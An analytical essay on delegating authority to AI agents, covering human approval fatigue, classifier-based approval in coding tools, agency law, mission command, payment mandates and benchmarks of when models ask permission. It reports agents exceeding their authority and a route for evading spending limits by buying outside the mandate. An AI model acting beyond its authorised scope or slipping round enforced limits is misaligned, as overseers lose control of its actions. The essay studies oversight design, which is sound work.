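Prior approval does little good if the approver seldom catches a harmful request, and someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may catch very few of the harmful ones. Researchers who study pilots encountered this problem decades ago, and they distinguish management by consent, in which an automatic system waits for a person to agree before it acts, from management by exception, in which it acts unless the person stops it. The finance officer manages the buyer by consent under per-action approval and by exception under the lapsing veto.

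### Consent in the cockpit

*Automation management strategies*, a survey of 206 airline pilots, found that they generally preferred management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the pilot approves. The reason they gave most often was control. They leaned towards management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the pilot objects, when they were short of time, had a heavy workload or were doing a less critical task.

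Pilots can consent to an action without knowing what they are agreeing to. Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, asked 30 Boeing 757 pilots to fly eight descents under instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a conflict, because either the instruction had incompatible goals or the aircraft's automation carried it out wrongly. The pilots could refuse what the automation proposed, but they often failed to notice the conflict, especially under time pressure. They did worst when the automation was at fault, and they were most likely to miss its errors when it did more than they expected.

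Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, describes how some flight computers also delete the altitude limits for the descent when a pilot enters a new landing runway. This makes sense if the aircraft will now land from the opposite direction, but not if it is only moving to a parallel runway. Pilots often miss the deletion because they tend to check that the aircraft is doing what they expect. Similarly, a finance officer who checks the price of 200 laptops could miss a three-year service contract on the second page.

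Management by exception has a different difficulty, which is deciding when to step in. *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, by Dekker and Woods, examines this problem in plans to give aircraft more choice over their own flight paths. An air traffic controller who steps in early may disrupt a flight that was in no danger, but one who waits may have too little time left to act.

*Teammates Instead of Tools* (Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches in a drone simulation. Its 41 participants supervised four drones that photographed soldiers and classified them as friendly, enemy or neutral. Under consent, the participant confirmed or changed each label. Under what the researchers called veto, the software confirmed its own labels and the participant could change them afterwards. Unlike the finance officer's veto, this one had no waiting period.

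Participants identified 89.1% of targets correctly under consent and 88.5% under veto, compared with 84.3% when they did all the labelling themselves. The difference between consent and veto was not significant. But the researchers had made the software mislabel two targets in every mission, and participants left more of these errors uncorrected under veto than under consent. When participants had to choose a safe route for a convoy, one chose wrongly under consent and two under veto, a difference too small to prove anything.

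### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

The same choice now arises in office work with coding agents. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, edits files and runs commands on a developer's computer, and it used to ask for approval by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

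Careful users could also approve 97% of requests. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine. The figure for plans shows that users do push back, but they may reject a safe plan because they want the program to work differently. A request to list the files in a folder gives them much less to disagree with.

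An experiment in the same publication provides better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if a tester approved it. The researchers also gave the commands to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to allow or block an action before it runs. Testers blocked 13.6% of the commands and the classifier blocked 89%.

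| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone. The testers blocked about 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed, so they added little where a second check was most needed. Six is a small number to base a conclusion on, however.

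Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking faster from the start. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it can't explain why testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early on.

The company was testing its own product and published the results to justify a new default. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake could not destroy anything they cared about. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what for. A developer with access to her employer's customer records might read requests more carefully than the testers did, or she might have stopped reading them after months of harmless ones.

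Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model labelled 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This supports the experiment's result only weakly, because users may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make it look less effective than it was.

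### What independent studies found

In the conference poster *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri describes human approval as a common safeguard but one of the least measured.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found a much smaller difference between people and software. 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to allow each action, another relied on an automated reviewer, and a third set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Yan's figures imply that people reviewing each action blocked about 60% of the unwanted actions, the automated reviewer about 54%, and the group that set rules about 40%. The gap between the first two is small enough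 to be due to chance.

People probably did better here than in Anthropic's experiment because more than a third of the requests were for unwanted actions. They had also judged eight examples beforehand, which may have made them more alert, and they had little time to get tired over 18 requests. Anthropic's testers might see their one dangerous command after dozens of routine ones, which is closer to how approvals work in practice.

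Fewer requests do not automatically make people more careful. Participants in the group with rules could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They received about 11 requests each instead of 18, yet blocked fewer unwanted actions than the people who had to approve everything. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133.

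People miss threats even when they are looking for them. In an online game with about 40,000 plays, players trying to spot dangerous commands missed about a third of them, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The game was not a controlled study, but its players had more reason to pay attention than Anthropic's testers, who didn't know what their study was measuring.

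One problem is that a request may not show the approver what an action will do. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of research and commercial products, found that most products show the user a raw command on a single line. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file to run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and identified user review as a factor in 105. In 80 reports the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request did not make the command's effects clear. These reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval prevents damage.

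However, developers do not treat all requests alike. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Participants said they considered an action's scope and risk, whether it fitted the task, how well they knew the agent and where it was running. How closely they looked also depended on time pressure and the consequences of a mistake. They may have described themselves as more careful than they were, but together with Yan's experiment, their accounts suggest that people can check some requests properly and that the 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention.

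### From approving to interrupting

Many developers had switched from consent to exception before the default changed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) compared with 5% for new users.

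Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible and resembles the pilots' preference for management by exception when they were busy. But an agent that never waits for approval also gives its user more opportunities to interrupt it. People who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session, so those who remained may have been more trusting from the start.

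The interruption rate is also weak evidence about safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical information or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help. It also reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interruption. An interruption also comes too late if the agent has already deleted files.

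The agent can also stop by itself to ask for clarification. Anthropic found that Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The agent chooses when to escalate rather than stopping at a fixed checkpoint, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Some users had gone further and removed the check. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some time bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Without an automated approver, these users would often have had none, which makes even an imperfect one more attractive.

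### When software does the approving

The classifier is part of auto mode, which became the default for several of Anthropic's subscription plans in August. By 12 November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a procedure in which the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to a classifier, which first applies a fast filter that leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it more carefully before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

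When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

The company tested the procedure on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone dangerously beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

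These rates help explain why a block goes back to the agent first. If ten actions in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would catch about eight and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. Because five in six of the blocked actions would be harmless, a user who had to review all 48 might soon approve them by habit.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed change to a program, for example, has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. If she reads the approval request, she has an advantage over any automated approver because she knows what she meant.

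Cursor, another company that makes coding tools, uses a similar classifier. It can open a file to see what a command would run, Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and users are interrupted at least once in about 7% of conversations. Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it misses, so their results show that the system is convenient but not how safe it is.

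Both systems keep prior approval, since the classifier still checks an action before it runs and can block it. The user has delegated approval to the classifier, much as a finance officer might tell a deputy to review orders on her behalf. The agent has more operational autonomy because it can work longer without the user, but it cannot overrule the classifier.

The agent may even lose real authority, meaning effective control over the decision, when a classifier replaces the human approver. In Anthropic's experiment, testers would have let 86% of the dangerous commands through and the classifier only 11%. An agent with an inattentive human approver can do almost anything it proposes, even though it formally needs permission every time. With the classifier, it needs the user's approval less often, but fewer of its dangerous proposals go through.

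A user who delegates approval has to trust the approver. The same company built the agent and its approver, and wrote the default rules about what to block. Users can change those rules, but many probably never will. If the approver misses the same problems as the agent, it adds little protection. A user who keeps the default without noticing it has also done little to authorise her new approver. This matters on Mateescu's view that people must be able to decide what they delegate.

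An approver could instead learn from the user. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) used decisions from 205 participants to develop an assistant that predicts whether someone would share a piece of data. It was right 66.9% of the time with no history from the user, and one to four earlier decisions improved its accuracy by 10.8%. But if a tired user approved 50 requests without reading them, the assistant would learn her habit of clicking yes. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

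### Keeping a person for what nobody can undo

Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers and staff rely on. This makes sense if human attention is scarce. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. By the 300th routine approval, the reviewer who gets 500 is likely to be approving requests without reading them.

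Irreversible actions may be rare enough for a person to check each one. In a sample of nearly a million actions, Anthropic estimated that 0.8% were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions a day would need approval for four. But the estimate came from a model that judged individual actions without seeing the whole task, and the rate must vary a lot. An agent that answers customers' emails all day would need approval far more often.

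Interrupting the user for a check is worthwhile when a mistake would be expensive enough. Suppose one in 1,000 of the actions that pass the classifier is still dangerous, and the user's time is worth £20 an hour. If a mistake would permanently lose £96,000, a ten-minute review that catches 60% of dangerous actions prevents an average loss of £57.60 and costs £3.33 of the user's time. A five-second glance that catches 5% prevents an average loss of £4.80 and costs about 3p. If the mistake would cost only £20 to repair, the same glance prevents an average loss of a tenth of a penny, which is less than the 3p it costs.

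Yan's results suggest that asking less often will not be enough. Users also need to see in the request what the action will do and whether anyone can reverse it. Salerno and colleagues recommend making reversibility clearer for this reason. They also recommend letting users reject either one action or the whole approach, so that an agent told not to delete a database doesn't propose another way of deleting it. It is reasonable to expect people to check requests for irreversible actions better if those requests are rare and clearly labelled, but none of these experiments tested this, and nobody has measured how much better.

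A serious objection to relying on a person only for emergencies is that they may not know what is happening when they are needed. Olson warns that pilots can lose track of what an aircraft is doing when automation flies it, and may then struggle to intervene. Similarly, a developer who has ignored an agent for six hours may not know whether it should delete a database. The agent must wait while she finds out. Waiting is a good default for most irreversible actions, since the agent can usually delete the database tomorrow but can't restore it afterwards.

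Something also has to recognise which actions need the user's approval. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside it. An agent might copy customer records into a shared folder, which looks harmless, and later make the folder public. A classifier that doesn't connect the two steps will not flag the second for approval. Requiring approval for every action that makes data public, moves money or deletes live records avoids relying on the classifier. The user will then have to approve some harmless actions, but if the list of such actions is short, she may still have the patience to read each request.

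## Can an outcome be authorised in advance without approving each step?

If a user approves only payments, publications and deletions, her initial instruction has to authorise everything else her agent does, and no instruction covers every case. Suppose the school's buyer has ordered the 200 laptops, but on 27 August the supplier says only 150 will arrive by 1 September. The buyer could hire 50 machines for a month, buy 50 of another model or let some pupils wait. The authority mentioned none of these options, so he has to work out which it has already authorised. If he asks about every such gap, he is again seeking approval for each action.

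### How the law fills gaps in instructions

The Restatement (Third) of Agency, a 2006 summary of American agency law, which governs people who act for others, bases an agent's authority on what he reasonably believes the principal wants. He may do what the principal has told him to do, and whatever is necessary or incidental to her objectives as he reasonably understands them when he decides how to act. His understanding must fit what she has said and done, and what a reasonable person in his position would infer from it.

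Under this rule, the buyer can probably hire the 50 laptops. The September deadline suggests that the authority wants machines in classrooms when term starts, and a month's hire for £1,500 keeps him within budget. Buying 50 tablets instead is more doubtful, because the lessons may need keyboards.

The words "when he decides how to act" also mean that an agent can lose authority without anyone withdrawing it. If the buyer learns on 20 August that the school is about to close, he can't reasonably believe that his principal still wants 200 laptops. Similarly, if a principal authorised Shajari's trading agent on the assumption that markets would be calm, a crisis could limit the agent to making recommendations, even though nobody had changed it or its instructions.

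Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the drafting of the Restatement, has argued that an agent's duty of loyalty also governs how he reads his instructions. He must interpret them in the principal's interest, not look for a reading that suits himself. For example, a buyer told to use a "local supplier" can't decide that the term includes his sister's computer shop 40 miles away.

In the English case *Ireland v Livingston* (1872), a merchant ordered 500 tons of sugar from agents in Mauritius and said that 50 tons more or less did not matter. The agents could get only about 400 tons at his price and shipped that. The House of Lords held that the merchant had to accept the sugar even though he read the order differently, because it was ambiguous and the agents had acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of it.

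In *European Asian Bank v Punjab and Sind Bank* (1983), the Court of Appeal added that an agent who can see that his instructions are ambiguous may have to ask what they mean, especially now that asking is easy. A letter from the sugar agents in Mauritius took weeks, but the buyer can telephone the authority about the tablets in five minutes, so he would have a weaker defence than they did if he guessed wrong. An AI agent can send a question in less than a second, but its user still has to stop and answer it.

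### Orders that state a purpose

In the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), a doctrine manual, the commander's orders set out the result she wants, its purpose and any limits, and her subordinates choose the means. Soldiers often can't telephone anyone for approval. The Lightning Press' *Mission Command*, a guide to the doctrine, explains that subordinates also often understand a battle better than their commander does. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may become impassable or a unit may use up its supplies too fast.

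The purpose matters most when the task becomes impossible. Suppose a commander orders a platoon to secure a bridge by noon so that a convoy can cross the river, and the platoon finds that the bridge has collapsed. A leader who knows the purpose can look for a place where the trucks could ford the river, while one who knows only the task can only report back. The authority could help its buyer in the same way by adding "so that every pupil has a working laptop on the first day of term", which would leave him in little doubt that he may hire the missing 50.

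An agent can also go too far in pursuing a purpose if nothing limits it. The buyer could spend £140,000 on express delivery from three suppliers to make sure every pupil gets a laptop. The commander's limits, like the authority's £100,000 ceiling, rule out some methods that she would never accept.

Mission command needs more than well-written orders. The U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command* lists its seven principles as competence, trust, shared understanding, mission orders, commander's intent, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Officers build the first three over years of training together. An authority that installed an AI buyer last week has little basis for any of these three, even if it states its purpose clearly.

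Commanders may also announce mission command without practising it. General Townsend, who led the Army's training command, said that many soldiers found the approach "confusing or insincere". Senior leaders blamed years of mandatory training, which had left junior leaders few chances to lead. An authority could make the same mistake by telling its buyer to use his judgement and then requiring a form for every decision.

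### Four tests for an action

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, try to state such an authorisation precisely enough for software to apply it. They call the set of actions that an agent may take without asking its delegation envelope. An action is inside the envelope only if it passes four tests:

- Meaning: is this what the principal asked for?
- Evidence: does the agent rely on current information from permitted sources?
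- Method: does it follow the permitted procedure?
- Authority: may this agent do this, in this role?

The agent acts on its own within limits approved in advance and asks when an action is close to them. If an action falls outside the limits, the agent refers the matter to someone with more authority or does nothing. In one example, an agent rebooks an employee's trip after a meeting moves. It may hold a seat on a domestic flight in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200. It asks about an increase close to that limit, and it must not buy a ticket or change an international trip without approval.

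Suppose the school authority requires three quotes, none more than a week old, and bars suppliers in which the buyer holds shares. The table applies the four tests to three possible orders for 200 laptops.

| Test | £480 each from a known supplier | £497 each plus £800 for delivery | £450 each from a firm the buyer part-owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Pass | Unclear: does the ceiling include delivery? | Pass |
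| Evidence | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Method | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Authority | Pass | Unclear, for the same reason | Fail |
| What the buyer should do | Order | Ask | Refer it to the authority or drop it |

The second order comes to £100,200. The finance officer can settle whether the buyer may place it by explaining what the ceiling means, and her answer will cover similar orders in future. The third order is the cheapest, at £6,000 less than the first, and the laptops may be excellent, but the buyer has no authority to place it. Explaining the terms won't change that, because only someone who can waive the rule about shares can approve the order.

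An agent often can't be certain that an action passes. Armesto and Kolb therefore also define a version of the envelope that uses probabilities, in which the agent may take an action *a* only if:

P(*a* passes all four tests) ≥ *α*(*R*)

*R* measures how severe the action's consequences could be, and the required confidence *α* never falls as *R* rises. All four tests must pass. If the agent is 97% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it is only about 89% sure that all four pass (0.97⁴).

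Armesto and Kolb do not say how high *α* should be, but one can derive a figure from the cost of asking. Let *p* be the chance that the action is authorised, *L* the loss if it isn't, and *d* the cost of a question. Acting without asking loses (1 − *p*)*L* on average. If a question would always prevent an unauthorised action, the agent should act without asking only when this is no more than *d*, which means:

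*p* ≥ 1 − *d*/*L*

If a question costs £10, the agent should act without asking only when it is at least 90% sure the action is authorised if a mistake would lose £100, 99% sure if it would lose £1,000, and 99.99% sure if it would lose £96,000. If the approver is inattentive and catches only half of the unauthorised actions, asking her prevents half as much loss, so the agent has less reason to ask and the figure for £1,000 falls to 98%.

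The rule's reliability depends on how accurately the agent estimates *p*. An agent that is always 99.99% sure will never ask, and Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates may be inaccurate or open to manipulation. They also limit sequences of actions, since permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Without such limits, the school's buyer could place two £60,000 orders, each below the ceiling.

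Nobody has tested the framework yet, and the two people who proposed it are executives at a company that develops this kind of software. The four questions could also make an agent tiresome if the authority had to write detailed terms for every small task.

### A signed basket or a signed limit

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a set of technical rules for AI agents that shop and pay, lets users either approve each action or give an agent authority in advance. Google donated it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards, according to PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026). Version 0.2, released with the donation and still current in late August, added payments that an agent can make while the user is away.

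Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a user who is present sees the exact basket and price on a screen that no language model controls, and signs for that purchase alone. A user who will be away instead signs a mandate that sets limits. The agent later assembles a basket and signs it with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies then check the basket against the user's limits, using ordinary code that doesn't rely on a language model's judgement.

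AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* lists the limits a user can set, including acceptable products and quantities, permitted merchants, a price range, payment dates and a total budget for repeated payments. The authority could name three laptop models, five suppliers, a quantity of 200 and a maximum of £100,000, and let an agent choose among the 15 combinations of model and supplier. This is close to the capped delegation that did best in the economists' model.

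Before the user leaves, the agent has to tell her what it thinks she wants it to buy, and she confirms it. This may be a good time to ask for her attention, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of its plans but very few of its individual actions.

Limits are easier to write into a mandate than purposes. In one of the documentation's examples, a user wants two concert tickets as soon as they go on sale, close to the main stage, for no more than $1,000. Code can easily check the number of tickets and the price. But the standard limit on products is a list of acceptable items, so the user would have to list particular seats to make "close to the main stage" enforceable. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they also supply a procedure for checking them. Without a list of seats or a new kind of limit, the agent decides what counts as close, and the merchant's code cannot correct it.

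The same limit on products would cause trouble at the school if no supplier had 200 laptops in stock. A human buyer would probably get 120 from one supplier and 80 from another. An agent could not do so under one mandate, because the current rule does not let it split the listed items across several purchases. The authority would have to sign again, although it would almost certainly have agreed to the split.

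AP2 has a better way of settling when an agent should act and when it should ask the user. In Armesto and Kolb's scheme, the agent has to notice that it is unsure. Under AP2, a merchant or payment provider that can't tell whether a basket meets the user's limits can refuse to proceed until she approves it herself. An overconfident agent therefore can't always go ahead without consulting her.

### Can models tell when to ask?

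Most actions have no merchant to check them, so the agent's own judgement matters more. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested this judgement in ten models from five families. Each of its 156 short scenarios contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. In one scenario, a user asks the model to tidy away the generated files among her downloads. The model can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, because she has 30 days to restore it, but deleting it permanently is more doubtful.

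Three computer science students labelled the scenarios, and a majority agreed on 149 of them. The table compares the models' answers with the majority's. The last two columns show how often each model acted when the students would have held back, and how often it held back when they would have acted.

| Model | Agreement | Acted wrongly | Held back wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |
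| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 71.9% | 25.3% | 23.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.5% | 40.3% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.4% | 43.8% | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0% | 41.5% | 22.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 58.7% | 38.5% | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54.5% | 55.3% | 23.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 50.6% | 58.8% | 25.8% |

For nine of the ten models, acting too readily was the more common error. However, the students are a weak standard, because they split two to one on 70 scenarios and each agreed with the other two only 74% to 80% of the time. The best models therefore agreed with the students almost as often as the students agreed with one another.

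A high score also doesn't prove that a model responds to the details that matter. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for risky words and phrases that suggest missing information. It agreed with the students 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the models did. But the benchmark includes 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in one important respect, such as whether anyone can undo the action, and the rule's answer changed in only nine. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the students most often, yet raising the stakes didn't change how often it acted in any of the 12 pairs that tested this. By Armesto and Kolb's standard, it should have needed more confidence to act when the stakes were higher.

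Whether the user had requested the action affected the models much more. When she had asked for something narrower, every model acted less often, by 78 to 100 percentage points, but most of the students would still have acted in eight of those 12 cases. On this point the students were closer to agency law than the models, which acted like a buyer who won't hire the missing laptops because nobody told him to.

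The wording of the question also affected the answers. Pochampally put the same decisions to the models in five equivalent formats, and the share of cases in which a model acted shifted by between 4 percentage points (Claude Opus 4.8) and 52.5 (GPT-OSS-20B). Armesto and Kolb call an envelope unstable if it changes when someone paraphrases the terms. An authority whose AI buyer behaved like this could not be sure what it had authorised.

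The most worrying result is that every model asked the user less often when it had to do the tasks with simulated tools than when it only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgements but in only 4.2% of the tasks. The two tests differed in several ways. For example, the models doing the tasks weren't shown a proposed action, so some may have found a safer one that needed no permission. That probably doesn't explain the whole drop, since they used the originally proposed tool in 60% to 84% of the tasks.

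Clear rules helped a great deal. When Pochampally gave three of the models written policies that settled each case, they averaged at least 97% accuracy, and their only errors were six unnecessary questions. This is a good reason to write limits down. If the authority states that the £100,000 includes delivery, the buyer no longer has to ask about the second order. But the authority can't write a rule for every supplier's mishap, and the models' judgement was least reliable in cases that no rule covered.

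### What two developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents that describe how they want their models to behave, and both discuss when an agent should stop.

The September 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec says an agent should work within a scope that it and the user both understand. The scope covers which smaller goals the agent may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money or disclosing data, and which questions it may ask. It must also include a time or condition at which the agent stops unless the user renews the scope. The user can state all of this explicitly or leave some of it to context. The agent should keep strictly to the scope until the user changes it, and even slight doubt about a step that is hard to reverse may be a reason to confirm with the user.

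Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, relies more on the model's judgement of when to pause. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Anthropic wants Claude to look for ways to avoid the delay, such as asking a question and working on something else meanwhile, or making choices that people can easily reverse. The best time to pause is usually just before a destructive action. Anthropic also warns Claude against persuading itself that a safeguard doesn't apply to the current case, and prefers it to report that it can't do a task as specified.

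OpenAI and Anthropic agree that irreversible steps deserve the most caution. OpenAI's approach looks more like a signed mandate, with terms set at the outset and an expiry date. Anthropic's is closer to mission command, because it explains why the agent should ask for approval and lets it decide when. It is easier to check afterwards whether an agent kept to an agreed scope, but an agent using its judgement can respond better to events that nobody foresaw.

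Neither document proves that the models behave as described. In DelegationBench, the Claude models and the three GPT-5.6 models acted in 37% to 55% of the cases where the students would have held back. The companies may see those cases differently from the students, but gaps this large suggest that a user shouldn't assume her agent will stop where she wants it to.

### An agent that leaves its scope

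The main objection to authorising an outcome is that it relies on the agent to respect limits while nobody is watching. Pochampally describes AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases in which agents exceeded their authority. The four models tested did something unauthorised in 10.5% to 26.6% of runs. They did so more often under ordinary pressure to finish a task than when an attacker had planted instructions. Agents that asked the user before acting overstepped less often, although this may be partly because more cautious agents ask more.

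These findings do not automatically favour approving each action. "Ask before you pay" is itself a limit on the agent, and an agent that ignores a £100,000 ceiling might ignore that rule too. Approval protects the authority only if something outside the agent, such as the bank's software, withholds the money until the finance officer agrees. The same software could enforce the ceiling without asking her about each order, so the fair comparison is between enforced approval and enforced limits.

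Enforced limits cap the loss, which an agent's good intentions can't do, but they are weaker against an order that meets every written term and still defeats the purpose. An AI buyer might spend £99,000 on 200 laptops of a permitted model that can't run the school's software. The merchant's code would accept the order, though a finance officer who read it carefully might notice the problem. If the authority can return the laptops within 30 days, it may prefer to take that risk and inspect one on arrival. If the sale is final, it has good reason to keep the approval step for that order, even after setting every limit it can think of.

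An agent may also evade spending limits if it has another way to spend the money. AP2's merchants check baskets that reach them through the protocol, but an agent that also had the school's card number and a web browser might buy from a shop that never receives the mandate.

### Decisions people want to keep

The risk of a bad result is only one reason to keep a decision. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each participant considered nine tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, such as travel, health, money and creative work, and said how much of each task an AI system should do if it could do all of it.

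People were more willing to hand over communication and travel than mental health, physical health and professional tasks. They wanted more automation when they trusted the agent, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money, and less when they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries varied a lot between areas of life but did not predict how much automation people wanted once Wheeler and colleagues had accounted for the other factors.

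Respondents who wanted some automation also described how the AI should work. Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work while a person stays involved or keeps the final say. The answers give more support to the AI doing much of the work than to a person staying involved or keeping the final say. About 66% included a request for help or collaboration and 48% asked the AI to carry out the task, with some asking for both. Only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. The others wouldn't necessarily give up that right, since some may have thought it too obvious to mention.

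All the tasks were hypothetical, people who had never used AI could not take part, and the link with fulfilment is only a correlation. Still, it suggests that Armesto and Kolb's severity score leaves out how much people value making a choice themselves. A woman might let an agent spend £600 on flights to her sister's wedding but insist on choosing the £40 present herself, even though she could return the present but not the tickets. Raz made a similar point about the matchmaker, that choosing for oneself can matter more than choosing well. An agent could not infer her preference from the price or the returns policy, so she would have to tell it.
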